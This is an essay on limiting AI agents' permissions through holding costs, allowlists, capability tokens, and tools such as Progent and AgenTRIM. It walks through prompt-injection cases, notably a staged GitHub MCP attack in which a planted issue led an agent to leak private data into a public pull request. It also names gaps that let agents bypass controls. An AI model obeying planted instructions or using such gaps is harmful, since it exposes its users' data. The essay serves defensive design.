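# Charging AI agents for the permissions they hold

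## How agents come to hold permissions they do not use

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other systems, for example by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or changing code. Each action requires a permission, which is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. Organisations commonly give an agent its permissions before it starts and leave them unchanged while it works. Because nobody knows in advance exactly what the agent will have to do, the set tends to be generous. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, an old rule in security engineering that a program should get only the authority its job requires. A proposal from October 2026 would support the rule by charging the agent for each permission for as long as it holds it, whether or not it uses it. There are few measurements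 so far of whether this holding cost would leave agents with less authority than a static allowlist, a list of permitted tools that someone fixes before the agent starts, so the answer rests mostly on argument.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent's planner, usually a language model running in a loop, chooses the next action. It receives the task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as a code editor or a chat program, and it handles the user's authorisation decisions. The host creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. The server wraps a service such as GitHub, the code-hosting site, and offers the service's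 operations as tools, each with a name, a description and a list of expected inputs. The client fetches the list of tools, the planner picks one, and the client sends the call. MCP's documentation on tools calls them "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the user's request. The same documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

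A tool is of little use without a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets its bearer exercise a set of permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), the October proposal, describes two ways an agent can get credentials. A user can delegate, so that the agent acts with the user's own access, or an organisation can give the agent an identity and credentials of its own. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions warns that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent uses one of these arrangements or a mix, and that this choice determines who is accountable when something goes wrong. The Model Context Protocol does not settle this either. Under its *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, and servers that run as local processes should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice means from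 settings the user stored on the machine beforehand.

A valid credential also doesn't prove that an action is authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines whether policy and delegation allow this particular action. An agent can present a valid token for an operation that its user never meant to delegate, and the service that receives the request usually has no information about the task.

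### A broad token and a small task

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, using a "classic" personal access token with the scope `repo`. A credential's scope determines which operations it allows. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can reach. The programmer then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which takes only two read-only tools on that repository.

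Part of the excess comes from how coarse the scope is. GitHub's documentation for the server (2026) shows that `list_issues` requires the same `repo` scope as `create_or_update_file` and `merge_pull_request`, so a programmer who grants that scope to let an agent list issues also lets it change files and merge pull requests. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to reading a single repository. But according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, these do not support some uses, such as working across several organisations at once or contributing to public repositories where the user is not a member. A token limited to this task will also be too narrow if the programmer next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or to work in a different repository.

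Permissions also pile up over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. When the agent later has to fix what it finds, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on. Tokens can accumulate permissions in a similar way on a smaller scale. When a call fails for lack of scope, the MCP specification has the client request a new token that covers the newly required scopes and all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. But the procedure includes no way to narrow the set, so over a long job the token can come to cover everything that any step has needed.

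People could trim an agent's permissions later, but a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests they seldom do. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that only a quarter of them put an explicit definition of what an agent may do among their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio blamed friction, saying that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better but rarely do. Illumio has a commercial interest in this explanation, though the explanation fits Microsoft's account.

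### Held and exercised authority

An agent's held authority is the set of permissions it could use now, and its exercised authority is the set it has used. The coding assistant can use about 40 tools across every repository, but it has used only two kinds of read on one repository. Other kinds of accounts have this gap too. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, identities used 1% of their permissions. The gap is easy to miss because an activity log records only the permissions an agent has used.

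The authority an agent holds can be measured directly. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 things an agent might do with its access, such as opening a file of stored passwords or erasing files outside the project folder. It then reports which of them three coding agents could do under 13 configurations. OpenAI's Codex could do all 599 in its full-access mode and 597 in the modes that ask for approval, although nearly half of the actions in those modes needed a second party to agree. OpenCode could do the same 537 in both its ordinary and planning modes. Its planning mode restricts normal file editing but leaves the command line open, which can also be used to edit files.

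The name of a setting is a poor guide to the permissions an agent holds, and the list of tools shown to the planner is only slightly better. GitHub's server has a read-only option that removes the write tools from the list, but the token can still write if the agent finds another way to use it. The list can also include tools that the agent lacks permission to use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and leaves GitHub's interface to reject the calls that the token does not cover (GitHub, 2026).

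Unused permissions are a risk mainly because someone else may get to decide how the agent uses them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security firm Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, demonstrates this attack against the set-up in the example. The researchers made a demo account with one public repository, which held a Pacman game, and several private ones. They posted an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could, with instructions in its text. Then, playing the user, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue, pulled material from the private repositories into its context, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one, where anyone could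 read it. The material included the name of a private project, the fictional user's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

The attack was staged, with no real victim, and it leaked more personal and project information than source code. It did not need a bug in GitHub's server, because the token permitted both the reads from the private repositories and the pull request. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token restricted to reading the one public repository would have prevented the leak. The agent might still have obeyed the planted text, but GitHub would have refused the calls.

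In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Each part is ordinary by itself, and the danger comes from an agent holding all three, so a check that looks at one call at a time can pass them all. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), several open proposals would add labels to tools so that a client can detect when a session has all three. Any pricing scheme needs some ceilings, such as a rule that an agent may never hold a given combination of permissions, whatever it pays.

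Permissions an agent does not need can also cause harm without an attacker. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to change one employee's manager. Three of its tools go through the normal personnel workflow and three bypass it, one by writing directly to the employee database. All six work and the agent is authorised to use them all, so access control blocks none of them and the planner decides which to use. Choosing a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do the task is called over-privileged selection, and a mistake made with the stronger tool has wider effects.

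### Charging for requests, for use or for holding

Anyone who prices permissions has to decide whether to charge an agent for requesting them, using them, or holding them. These options give the agent quite different incentives.

Suppose the coding assistant gets write access to a repository at nine in the morning, spends six minutes pushing a fix, and keeps the access until five in the afternoon. Suppose also that it is charged one of three invented prices, which are 10 units per request, 3 units per minute of use, or 3 units per minute of holding. Six minutes of use cost 18 units, while eight hours of holding cost 480 × 3 = 1,440 units, eighty times as much. The table compares this assistant with one that gives up the access as soon as it has pushed the fix.

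| What sets off the charge | Permission kept for eight hours | Permission released after six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | 10 | 10 |
| Each minute of use | 18 | 18 |
| Each minute of holding | 1,440 | 18 |

Only the comparison across each row is meaningful, not the sizes of the numbers. Only the holding cost lowers the charge for an assistant that releases its access. A charge on requests can even encourage an assistant to keep access it isn't using. If a second six-minute fix comes up in the afternoon, an assistant that released its access in the morning is charged 20 units for two requests, while one that kept it is charged 10. Under the holding cost, the assistant that released its access is charged 36 units and the one that kept it is charged 1,440.

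A charge per use still gives the planner a reason to prefer the personnel workflow to the raw database, because the charge applies when the planner chooses between them. But it cannot reduce the permissions an attacker finds. In the GitHub attack, a charge per use would have begun with the agent's first read of a private repository, when the agent was already following the planted instruction. A charge for holding permissions would have had to work earlier, by giving the agent (or whoever set it up) a reason not to hold access to the private repositories while it read strangers' issues. Earlier pricing schemes mostly charged for access or execution, whereas Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa charge by the minute for the permissions the agent holds.

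### What would count as an improvement

Comparing a holding cost with an allowlist takes a common measure, and the natural one is authority-time: held authority, weighted by its power, multiplied by how long the agent holds it. For an agent that holds permissions x, each with weight w(x), for t(x) minutes,

authority-time = Σ w(x) · t(x).

The weights are a matter of judgement. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or deciding who may do what). An assistant that spends ten minutes summarising issues needs one read permission, which comes to 1 × 10 = 10 units of authority-time. If the programmer has 50 repositories and the token allows reading and writing in each, the assistant holds 50 × (1 + 3) × 10 = 2,000 units over the same ten minutes.

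A fair comparison between the October proposal and an allowlist has to count all the permissions an agent holds under each. The proposal gives each agent a small free baseline and counts only the authority above it. That is reasonable within the scheme, but under an allowlist everything the agent holds is baseline, so the score would be zero.

Authority-time is also misleading on its own. An agent with no permissions scores zero but gets nothing done, so comparisons must hold the completed work constant. The weights track an agent's power to change things, not the sensitivity of what it can read, so a salary file counts as one read. The GitHub attack needed only a few reads and one write for a few minutes, which adds up to very little authority-time. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe if it can combine permissions in that way. Even if it can't, the score measures exposure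 and does not predict harm, since a disclosure can take seconds.

If an agent completes the same tasks under the same ceilings, does it accumulate less authority-time under a holding cost than under a static allowlist wide enough for all of those tasks? The allowlist's width matters because it is the source of the allowlist's authority-time. If the tasks are all alike, the list can be tight, and a holding cost may save very little.

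### Who would pay

"The agent pays" can mean several things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The planner can be charged through a privilege budget, a limited account that a trusted component outside the model, the issuer, keeps and enforces. The planner then needs to see the charges and be able to give permissions back. In the GitHub example it cannot give them back, because the programmer supplied the token and the planner cannot swap it for one with fewer permissions. A charge would change nothing there until an issuer stood between the planner and GitHub. The planner also needs a reason to economise, and a language model has none built in. The October proposal relies on an empty budget stopping the task.

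A developer could instead add a penalty for authority to the training reward, so that the model learns to prefer less authority before deployment. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. A broker hidden from the model determines how much authority each proposed action requires, and the training distinguishes actions that stay within the task from those that exceed it. Because the broker assesses actions, this is closer to charging for using permissions than for holding them. The learned preference may not extend to unfamiliar tools, and it does not restrict the agent at run time if an injected instruction overrides it.

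The bill could instead go to the team that deploys the agent. This would charge the person who chose the `repo` scope, who has a budget and a manager to answer to. But a team makes this choice once, perhaps weeks before the task, and cannot release a permission partway through a job. It would most likely respond to a bill by issuing a narrower token and leaving it in place, which would improve the allowlist but keep it fixed.

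## Fixed allowlists and capability-based security

A static allowlist restricts an agent whether or not the agent cooperates. It needs only one trusted component outside the model, which checks each call against the list and refuses any that isn't on it. A charge for authority works only if the planner notices it and economises, or if the budget runs out. Parkinson and colleagues observe that most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model, so a holding cost has to improve on limits that already restrict agents considerably.

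### Why the limit belongs outside the model

Instructions that tell a model what it may do are only more text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on the user's own machine and can gain new abilities from add-ons written by strangers. These agents usually keep some of their security guidance in text files that become part of the prompt. Only the model applies this guidance, so text that the agent reads later can override it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the software around it to the kernel, the core of an operating system that decides which requests to carry out. Operating systems do not rely on programs to respect file permissions, because the kernel refuses requests that violate them.

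An allowlist works the same way. If the planner proposes `merge_pull_request`, which is not on the list, the call fails, whether the planner was following a planted instruction, had misunderstood the task or had a sound plan. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every tool call before it runs against a declarative policy, a set of rules written separately from the program. An auditor can read an allowlist before the agent starts and know the most the agent could ever do, but a price sets no such limit without ceilings.

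The bound holds only if the check covers every route to the resource. OpenCode's planning mode, for example, leaves the command line unchecked. The check also has to run where the person or program it restricts cannot reach it. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, warns that a logged-in user can bypass checks in the client software by intercepting its traffic.

Simple limits are not yet universal. Of the 35 developers of agent products studied in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), eight limited which tools their agents could reach or how they could use them, and nine controlled agents' access to data and tools. Some agents would probably benefit more from an ordinary allowlist than from any refinement of one.

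### One list for many tasks

A fixed allowlist is hard to get right because people write it for all the jobs an agent might get. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules loose enough for all of an agent's tasks won't stop attacks, and rules that fit one task will block the others. In the paper's example, the same agent might summarise emails, book a flight or reconcile a budget. Suppose these tasks need the permissions below, weighted as before at 1 for reading and 3 for writing.

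| Permission | Weight | Summarise emails | Book a flight | Reconcile a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | 1 | needed | | |
| Read the calendar | 1 | | needed | |
| Book and pay for flights | 3 | | needed | |
| Read bank transactions | 1 | | | needed |
| Edit the budget spreadsheet | 3 | | | needed |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If each task takes ten minutes, three exact lists add up to 10 + 40 + 40 = 90 units of authority-time. A single list that covers all three tasks gives the agent five permissions for thirty minutes, which is 9 × 30 = 270 units. The excess is greatest during the email summary, when the agent needs a weight of 1 and holds 9. During that task it also reads messages from strangers, and it could pay for a flight or look up bank transactions if one of them told it to. For n equally long tasks that share no permissions, one list accumulates n times as much authority-time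 as n exact lists. The difference is smaller when the tasks share many permissions.

The natural response is to set permissions task by task, as just-in-time access does, but then a person or a system has to write many more allowlists. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) states that fine-grained control requires comprehensive policies, and that an error in one can create a vulnerability or break the agent.

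Even an exact list of tools for each task can permit too much, because an attack can use the same tools as the task. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's standing order for the rent. The planted instruction calls for the same tool, but to redirect a different standing order to the attacker, so a list of tool names has to permit both calls or neither.

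Ajar generates calls that a task does not need, presents them to a defence without running the agent, and records which ones the defence would allow. It weights each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. Sharma and colleagues gave each task a list of exactly the tools its known solution uses. These lists allowed every call the tasks required, but they also allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, and left 99 of 609 attacks possible. When the lists also fixed each call's arguments (the account, the file, the amount), they allowed only 0.2% of the harm-weighted excess and left one attack possible, but blocked 9% of the required calls. Both results are reference points, because nobody has the solution to a live task in advance. They still show that much of the unneeded authority comes from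 which accounts or files a tool can reach.

### References that carry permission

Capability-based security ties permission to a particular object. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), when several users' programs had begun to share one computer. In their design, every running computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. The program uses an object by giving the position of its capability in the list. The system's supervisor keeps the list where the program cannot alter it, so the program cannot make up new capabilities.

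When references are unforgeable, knowing that an object exists, or what it is called, gives no access to it. An agent could work this way if the issuer kept the credentials and showed the planner only a numbered list of permissions, with entries such as "1: read issues in the public repository". Planted text could name a private repository, but the planner would have no number for it. Keeping the credentials out of the planner's context also stops an attacker from persuading the model to print them.

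Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or an error. They also called for systems to check every access and refuse by default, which is how an allowlist works. The principle includes no method for finding the smallest set of permissions a task requires, and for an agent that set can change at every step.

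Saltzer and Schroeder compared two ways to record who may do what. An access control list stays with the object and names the users who may use it. A capability stays with the user, like a ticket. Capabilities are quick to check and easy to pass on, but the owner of an object may find it hard to learn who has one or to revoke it. Access control lists make it easier to review and revoke access.

Access lists and capabilities differ in how programs use permissions and pass them on. Both record the same table of users and objects, access lists by column and capabilities by row, but in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro argue that they are equivalent only for a snapshot of that table. With access lists, a program names an object, and the system checks whether the program's identity gives it permission from any source. Permission that applies automatically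 because of who is asking is called ambient authority. With capabilities, a program cannot name an object without also presenting the permission to use it.

By this standard, GitHub's classic token is a poor capability, even though its bearer can pass it on. It applies to every repository the programmer can reach, and the agent chooses one by naming it in a request. The name and the permission come from different places, and an attacker may be able to supply the name.

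### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure on a commercial computer system in which a user named a file and a program used its own permission to write to it. Users could run a Fortran compiler on their programs and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operators let it write to the system directory where it kept them. That directory also contained the billing records, and one user named the billing file as the output file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

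The compiler had the operators' authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write the output, but no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. With capabilities, the user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not have passed a capability for it.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent follows instructions planted in untrusted content and acts on them with the user's authority. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent used the programmer's token to carry out an instruction written by the issue's author.

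Hardy's remedy only partly works for AI agents. His compiler was ordinary code, and would have written its output through whichever capability the user passed it. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's message as one body of text, and all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted data in this way. Planted text can therefore lead a model to misuse a capability that it has good reason to hold. A capability system protects an agent mainly by withholding capabilities, which in the GitHub attack would have meant giving the agent none for the private repositories.

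### Delegating to a sub-agent

Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of a capability, and revocation means withdrawing it later. Both matter when one agent hands part of its work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed delegation chain as one in which authority narrows as it passes from the user to the agent and its sub-agents.

Suppose a coordinating agent has to fix a bug in a repository called `shop`. The issuer gives it a capability for three operations there, which are reading issues, reading code and writing code. The coordinator first wants a sub-agent to go through 200 open issues and find the ones that describe the bug. That work requires only reading issues, so the coordinator creates a forwarder, a small program that stands in front of its own capability, passes on requests to read issues and refuses everything else. It gives the forwarder to the sub-agent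 and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. (If the coordinator is itself a language model, the forwarder has to run on the issuer's side, where neither agent can tamper with it.)

One of the issues contains a planted instruction to change the payment code. The sub-agent follows the instruction, and the forwarder blocks the write. The sub-agent has no other reference to the repository, so it cannot bypass the forwarder. If it starts a helper and passes the forwarder on, the helper gets the same narrow access. Once the sub-agent has sorted the issues, the coordinator can turn off the switch, and the sub-agent and helper lose access immediately. Miller, Yee and Shapiro use this arrangement, which David Redell described in the 1970s, to rebut the claim that nobody can take back a capability after passing it on.

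With the earlier weights, the sub-agent holds 1 and the coordinator holds 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If the coordinator had shared its own token, the sub-agent would also have held 5. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because it adds an agent without increasing the number of agents that must act together to do something. They note that this can happen when one agent starts another.

Attenuation does not reduce the coordinator's own authority. The coordinator keeps its full 5 while it waits for the sub-agent, so the total rises from 5 to 6. The sub-agent's report may also carry the planted instruction to the coordinator, which has permission to write code.

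### Macaroons

Classic GitHub tokens cannot form this chain because their holders cannot narrow the tokens' permissions. In *Macaroons* (2014), a paper on authorisation for cloud services, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues designed a token that any holder can narrow. A macaroon has a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that covers the whole list. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key.

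The service starts with a secret key k and an identifier n for the new token, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(k, n).

A holder who wants to add a caveat c₁, such as "only the repository `shop`", uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

Suppose the coordinator then adds c₂, "only reading issues", and c₃, "only before 14:10", which gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃). It passes the sub-agent n, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from its own key, compares the result with s₃ and checks that the request satisfies all three caveats. To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would need s₂, which it cannot recover from s₃. It can still add a fourth caveat before passing the token to a helper. Narrowing a token this way takes one HMAC computation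 per caveat and no contact with the service.

Revoking a macaroon takes more work. The service can discard k, but that cancels every token derived from it. The coordinator can set a short time limit if it can estimate how long the sub-agent will need. A macaroon can also include a caveat that requires fresh proof from a third party, such as a login service, and the holder loses access once that party stops supplying it. Until one of these takes effect, anyone who obtains a copy of the macaroon can use it within its caveats.

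### Limits on combinations

Narrow permissions can still combine into the lethal trifecta. An agent could repeat the GitHub leak with three macaroons, one for reading strangers' issues, one for reading a single private repository, and one for posting on a public page.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the combination. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

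- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta offers the rule as protection until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. To comply with the rule, its developer could restrict it to messages from trusted senders, keep it out of the existing inbox or have the user approve each reply. Each option removes something the user wanted from the assistant. Under a pricing scheme, the rule would limit the permissions an agent could hold.

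The rule applies to a session because releasing a permission does not undo what the agent did with it. An agent that has read a private file still has the contents in its context after it gives up access, and planted instructions remain there too. If a holding cost led the coding assistant to drop its access to private repositories before it opened strangers' issues, it could still leak what it had read. A ceiling therefore has to cover what an agent has already read as well as the permissions it holds now, or the agent has to start again with an empty context.

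Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change things might delete files or post in its user's name, even without access to private data. Whether the rule forbids this depends on how broadly one reads "sensitive systems".

### Progent: rules that narrow during the task

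Progent controls both the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted data. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. After a tool returns a result, the language model can propose new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, then new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

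A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The set of permitted calls can shrink without approval, but any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first rules allow the agent to search for that email and nothing else. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack. The agent needs three more tools to do this, and the wider rules need approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails and the agent then posts the summary.

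Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. It fell from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB, which has ten scenarios and five kinds of attack. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

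In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection if the user approves everything, so the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well the model wrote and updated the rules. When they kept the first rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and when a careful person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so review need not take much of a user's time. Three attacks aimed at the rule-writing model itself raised the success rate only slightly.

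In earlier tests, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Sharma and colleagues later checked this with newer models. Their agent completed 87.6% of AgentDojo's tasks without Progent. It completed the same share when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Progent's rules, and 82.5% when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them.

Ajar also measures the authority that Progent leaves open. With Sonnet 5 writing the rules, Progent would have allowed 10.3% of the harm-weighted excess and left 34 of the 609 attacks possible. The per-task lists of tool names were much looser, at 35.5% and 99 attacks. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's rules at the start of each task, the excess rose to about 16%, with almost no change in the share of required calls that got through. Some of the authority an agent needs at the start of a task is therefore unnecessary later, and removing it need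 not interfere with the work. This is the best evidence here that even a list fixed for a single task can be improved on.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, which people can easily get wrong, and that it does nothing about attacks on an agent's written answers. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The task requires permission to book a hotel, so reducing the agent's authority to what the task needs would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

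### AgenTRIM: tight control of high-risk tools

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose et al., 2026) classifies tools that only read as low-risk by default and tools that change something as high-risk. The planner proposes tool calls at each step. If they are all low-risk, it keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it has just proposed. If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls must wait for a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress, without seeing the planner's reasoning.

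The main test used AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacked versions, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table shows averages over five runs and includes two simpler defences from the same test.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| A model picks the tools before the task starts | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
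| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

Picking the tools in advance gives each task a static allowlist. This stopped most attacks but lowered task completion by about eight percentage points, presumably because the model sometimes left out a tool that the task turned out to need. AgenTRIM stopped more attacks and completed more tasks than the undefended agent. The higher completion rate probably came from reminding the agent of its task rather than from the restrictions. Repeating the user's request, which restricts nothing, raised completion slightly more than AgenTRIM did, and AgenTRIM's completion rate dropped significantly when Betser and colleagues removed the progress summary.

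AgenTRIM restricts read-only tools much less. In the Slack tasks, 12.7% of attacks still succeeded, mainly because of one planted instruction to visit a web page. Visiting a page counts as reading, so the tool stayed available, and this attack worked about half the time. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that read-only tools can be high-risk where data is confidential, and an organisation can reclassify them. But when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, task completion fell substantially. AgenTRIM also took about 1.8 times as long as the undefended agent and cost about twice as much.

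The results for Progent and AgenTRIM are not directly comparable. Both tests used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, yet 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in one test and 24.3% in the other. Both systems control tool calls but don't change the credentials the tools use. For example, Progent's rules don't apply to a built-in tool that bypasses its proxy.

### Giving permissions back

Capabilities make authority narrow and easy to pass on, but they give the holder no reason to return it. In the `shop` example, the coordinator still has permission to write code after it has fixed the bug. Keeping it has no downside for the coordinator and might save a request later, so a planner that optimizes only for finishing its tasks will keep it. The coordinator also gains nothing by turning off the sub-agent's forwarder.

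Progent and macaroons deal with this by leaving the decision to someone or something other than the current holder. Progent's rule-writing model infers from the task so far what the agent no longer needs, and whoever sets a macaroon's time limit has to guess how long the work will take, so either can be wrong. Sharma and colleagues gave Progent 1,432 calls that the agent was entitled to make at that point in its task, and Progent refused 325 of them. In 16 cases, it refused a call that it had allowed at another valid point in the same task.

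The planner may have better information about what it will do next. Charging it for the permissions it holds would give it a reason to use that information, much as rent does in some designs for capability-based markets. But a planner under an attacker's influence would spend its budget on the permissions the attacker wants, so the system would still need a fixed limit on which permissions the planner can hold.

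## Cloud right-sizing: removing permissions that go unused

Cloud providers already take back permissions without waiting for the holder to return them. Right-sizing compares what an account may do with what it has done, and removes some or all of the permissions it hasn't used. Whoever writes an allowlist has to predict what the work will require, whereas right-sizing relies mostly on a record of past work. If a program has run for three months without deleting a file, it probably doesn't need permission to delete files. Removing that permission should not disrupt the program, and it limits what an attacker who steals the program's credentials can do.

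### From the log to a smaller grant

The cloud provider logs the calls each account makes. Software then compares the account's permissions with the log for a recent period, commonly 90 days, and lists the permissions that don't appear in it. It often drafts a smaller grant. Someone responsible for the account accepts or rejects the change.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, identifies unused permissions with IAM Access Analyzer (IAM stands for identity and access management). According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the tool monitors every user and every role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It reports unused roles, passwords and access keys, as well as individual permissions that a role has not used within a period the owner chooses. The default period was 90 days when AWS introduced the feature. An owner who wants to keep a role can archive the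 finding. AWS charges a monthly fee for each role and user it analyses for unused access.

Google's equivalent is the IAM recommender. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, it compares the permissions an account holds with those it used in the last 90 days, then suggests revoking a role or replacing it with a smaller one. It normally needs 90 days of history first. Owners can lower this minimum to 60 or 30 days for roles granted on a project, though Google warns that the recommendations may be less accurate. Recommendations for the three broadest roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer) are free at the level of a project, folder or organisation, and most of the rest require a paid tier of Google's security service.

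Google offers a choice between a smaller custom role, which the customer has to maintain, and a smaller ready-made role, which Google maintains. The ready-made role can still include many permissions that the account has never used.

Neither company's tool removes anything until the owner acts, and owners have reason to hesitate. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* describes looking at an unused role and wondering whether someone would need it to rebuild a system in an emergency. The log doesn't show whether they would, so the finding goes unresolved. Sonrai sells a competing product, but any tool that infers need from use has this problem.

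### How large the gap is

Most figures on unused permissions come from companies that sell tools for removing them. The best known is from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. It found that identities (the accounts of people and programs) used 1% of the permissions granted to them, and that more than 60% of identities had used none in the previous 90 days. The report ends by inviting readers to try Microsoft's own permissions product.

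The 1% figure is low partly because there are so many permissions to count. Microsoft found that more than half of identities were "super admins", with access to everything, and that the major clouds had over 40,000 permissions between them. An administrator who held all 40,000 and regularly used 400 would score 1%, even though 400 is a lot of different operations for one person to use. A few very broad grants can therefore produce most of the gap between permissions granted and permissions used, though that doesn't make the unused 39,600 safe.

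Other vendors' estimates differ by a few percentage points. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that the 209 million identities in its customers' clouds used 2% of their permissions in 2023. The security company Permiso reported 5.3% for users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Permiso also found that vendors of cloud security tools used only 11% of the permissions their customers had granted them.

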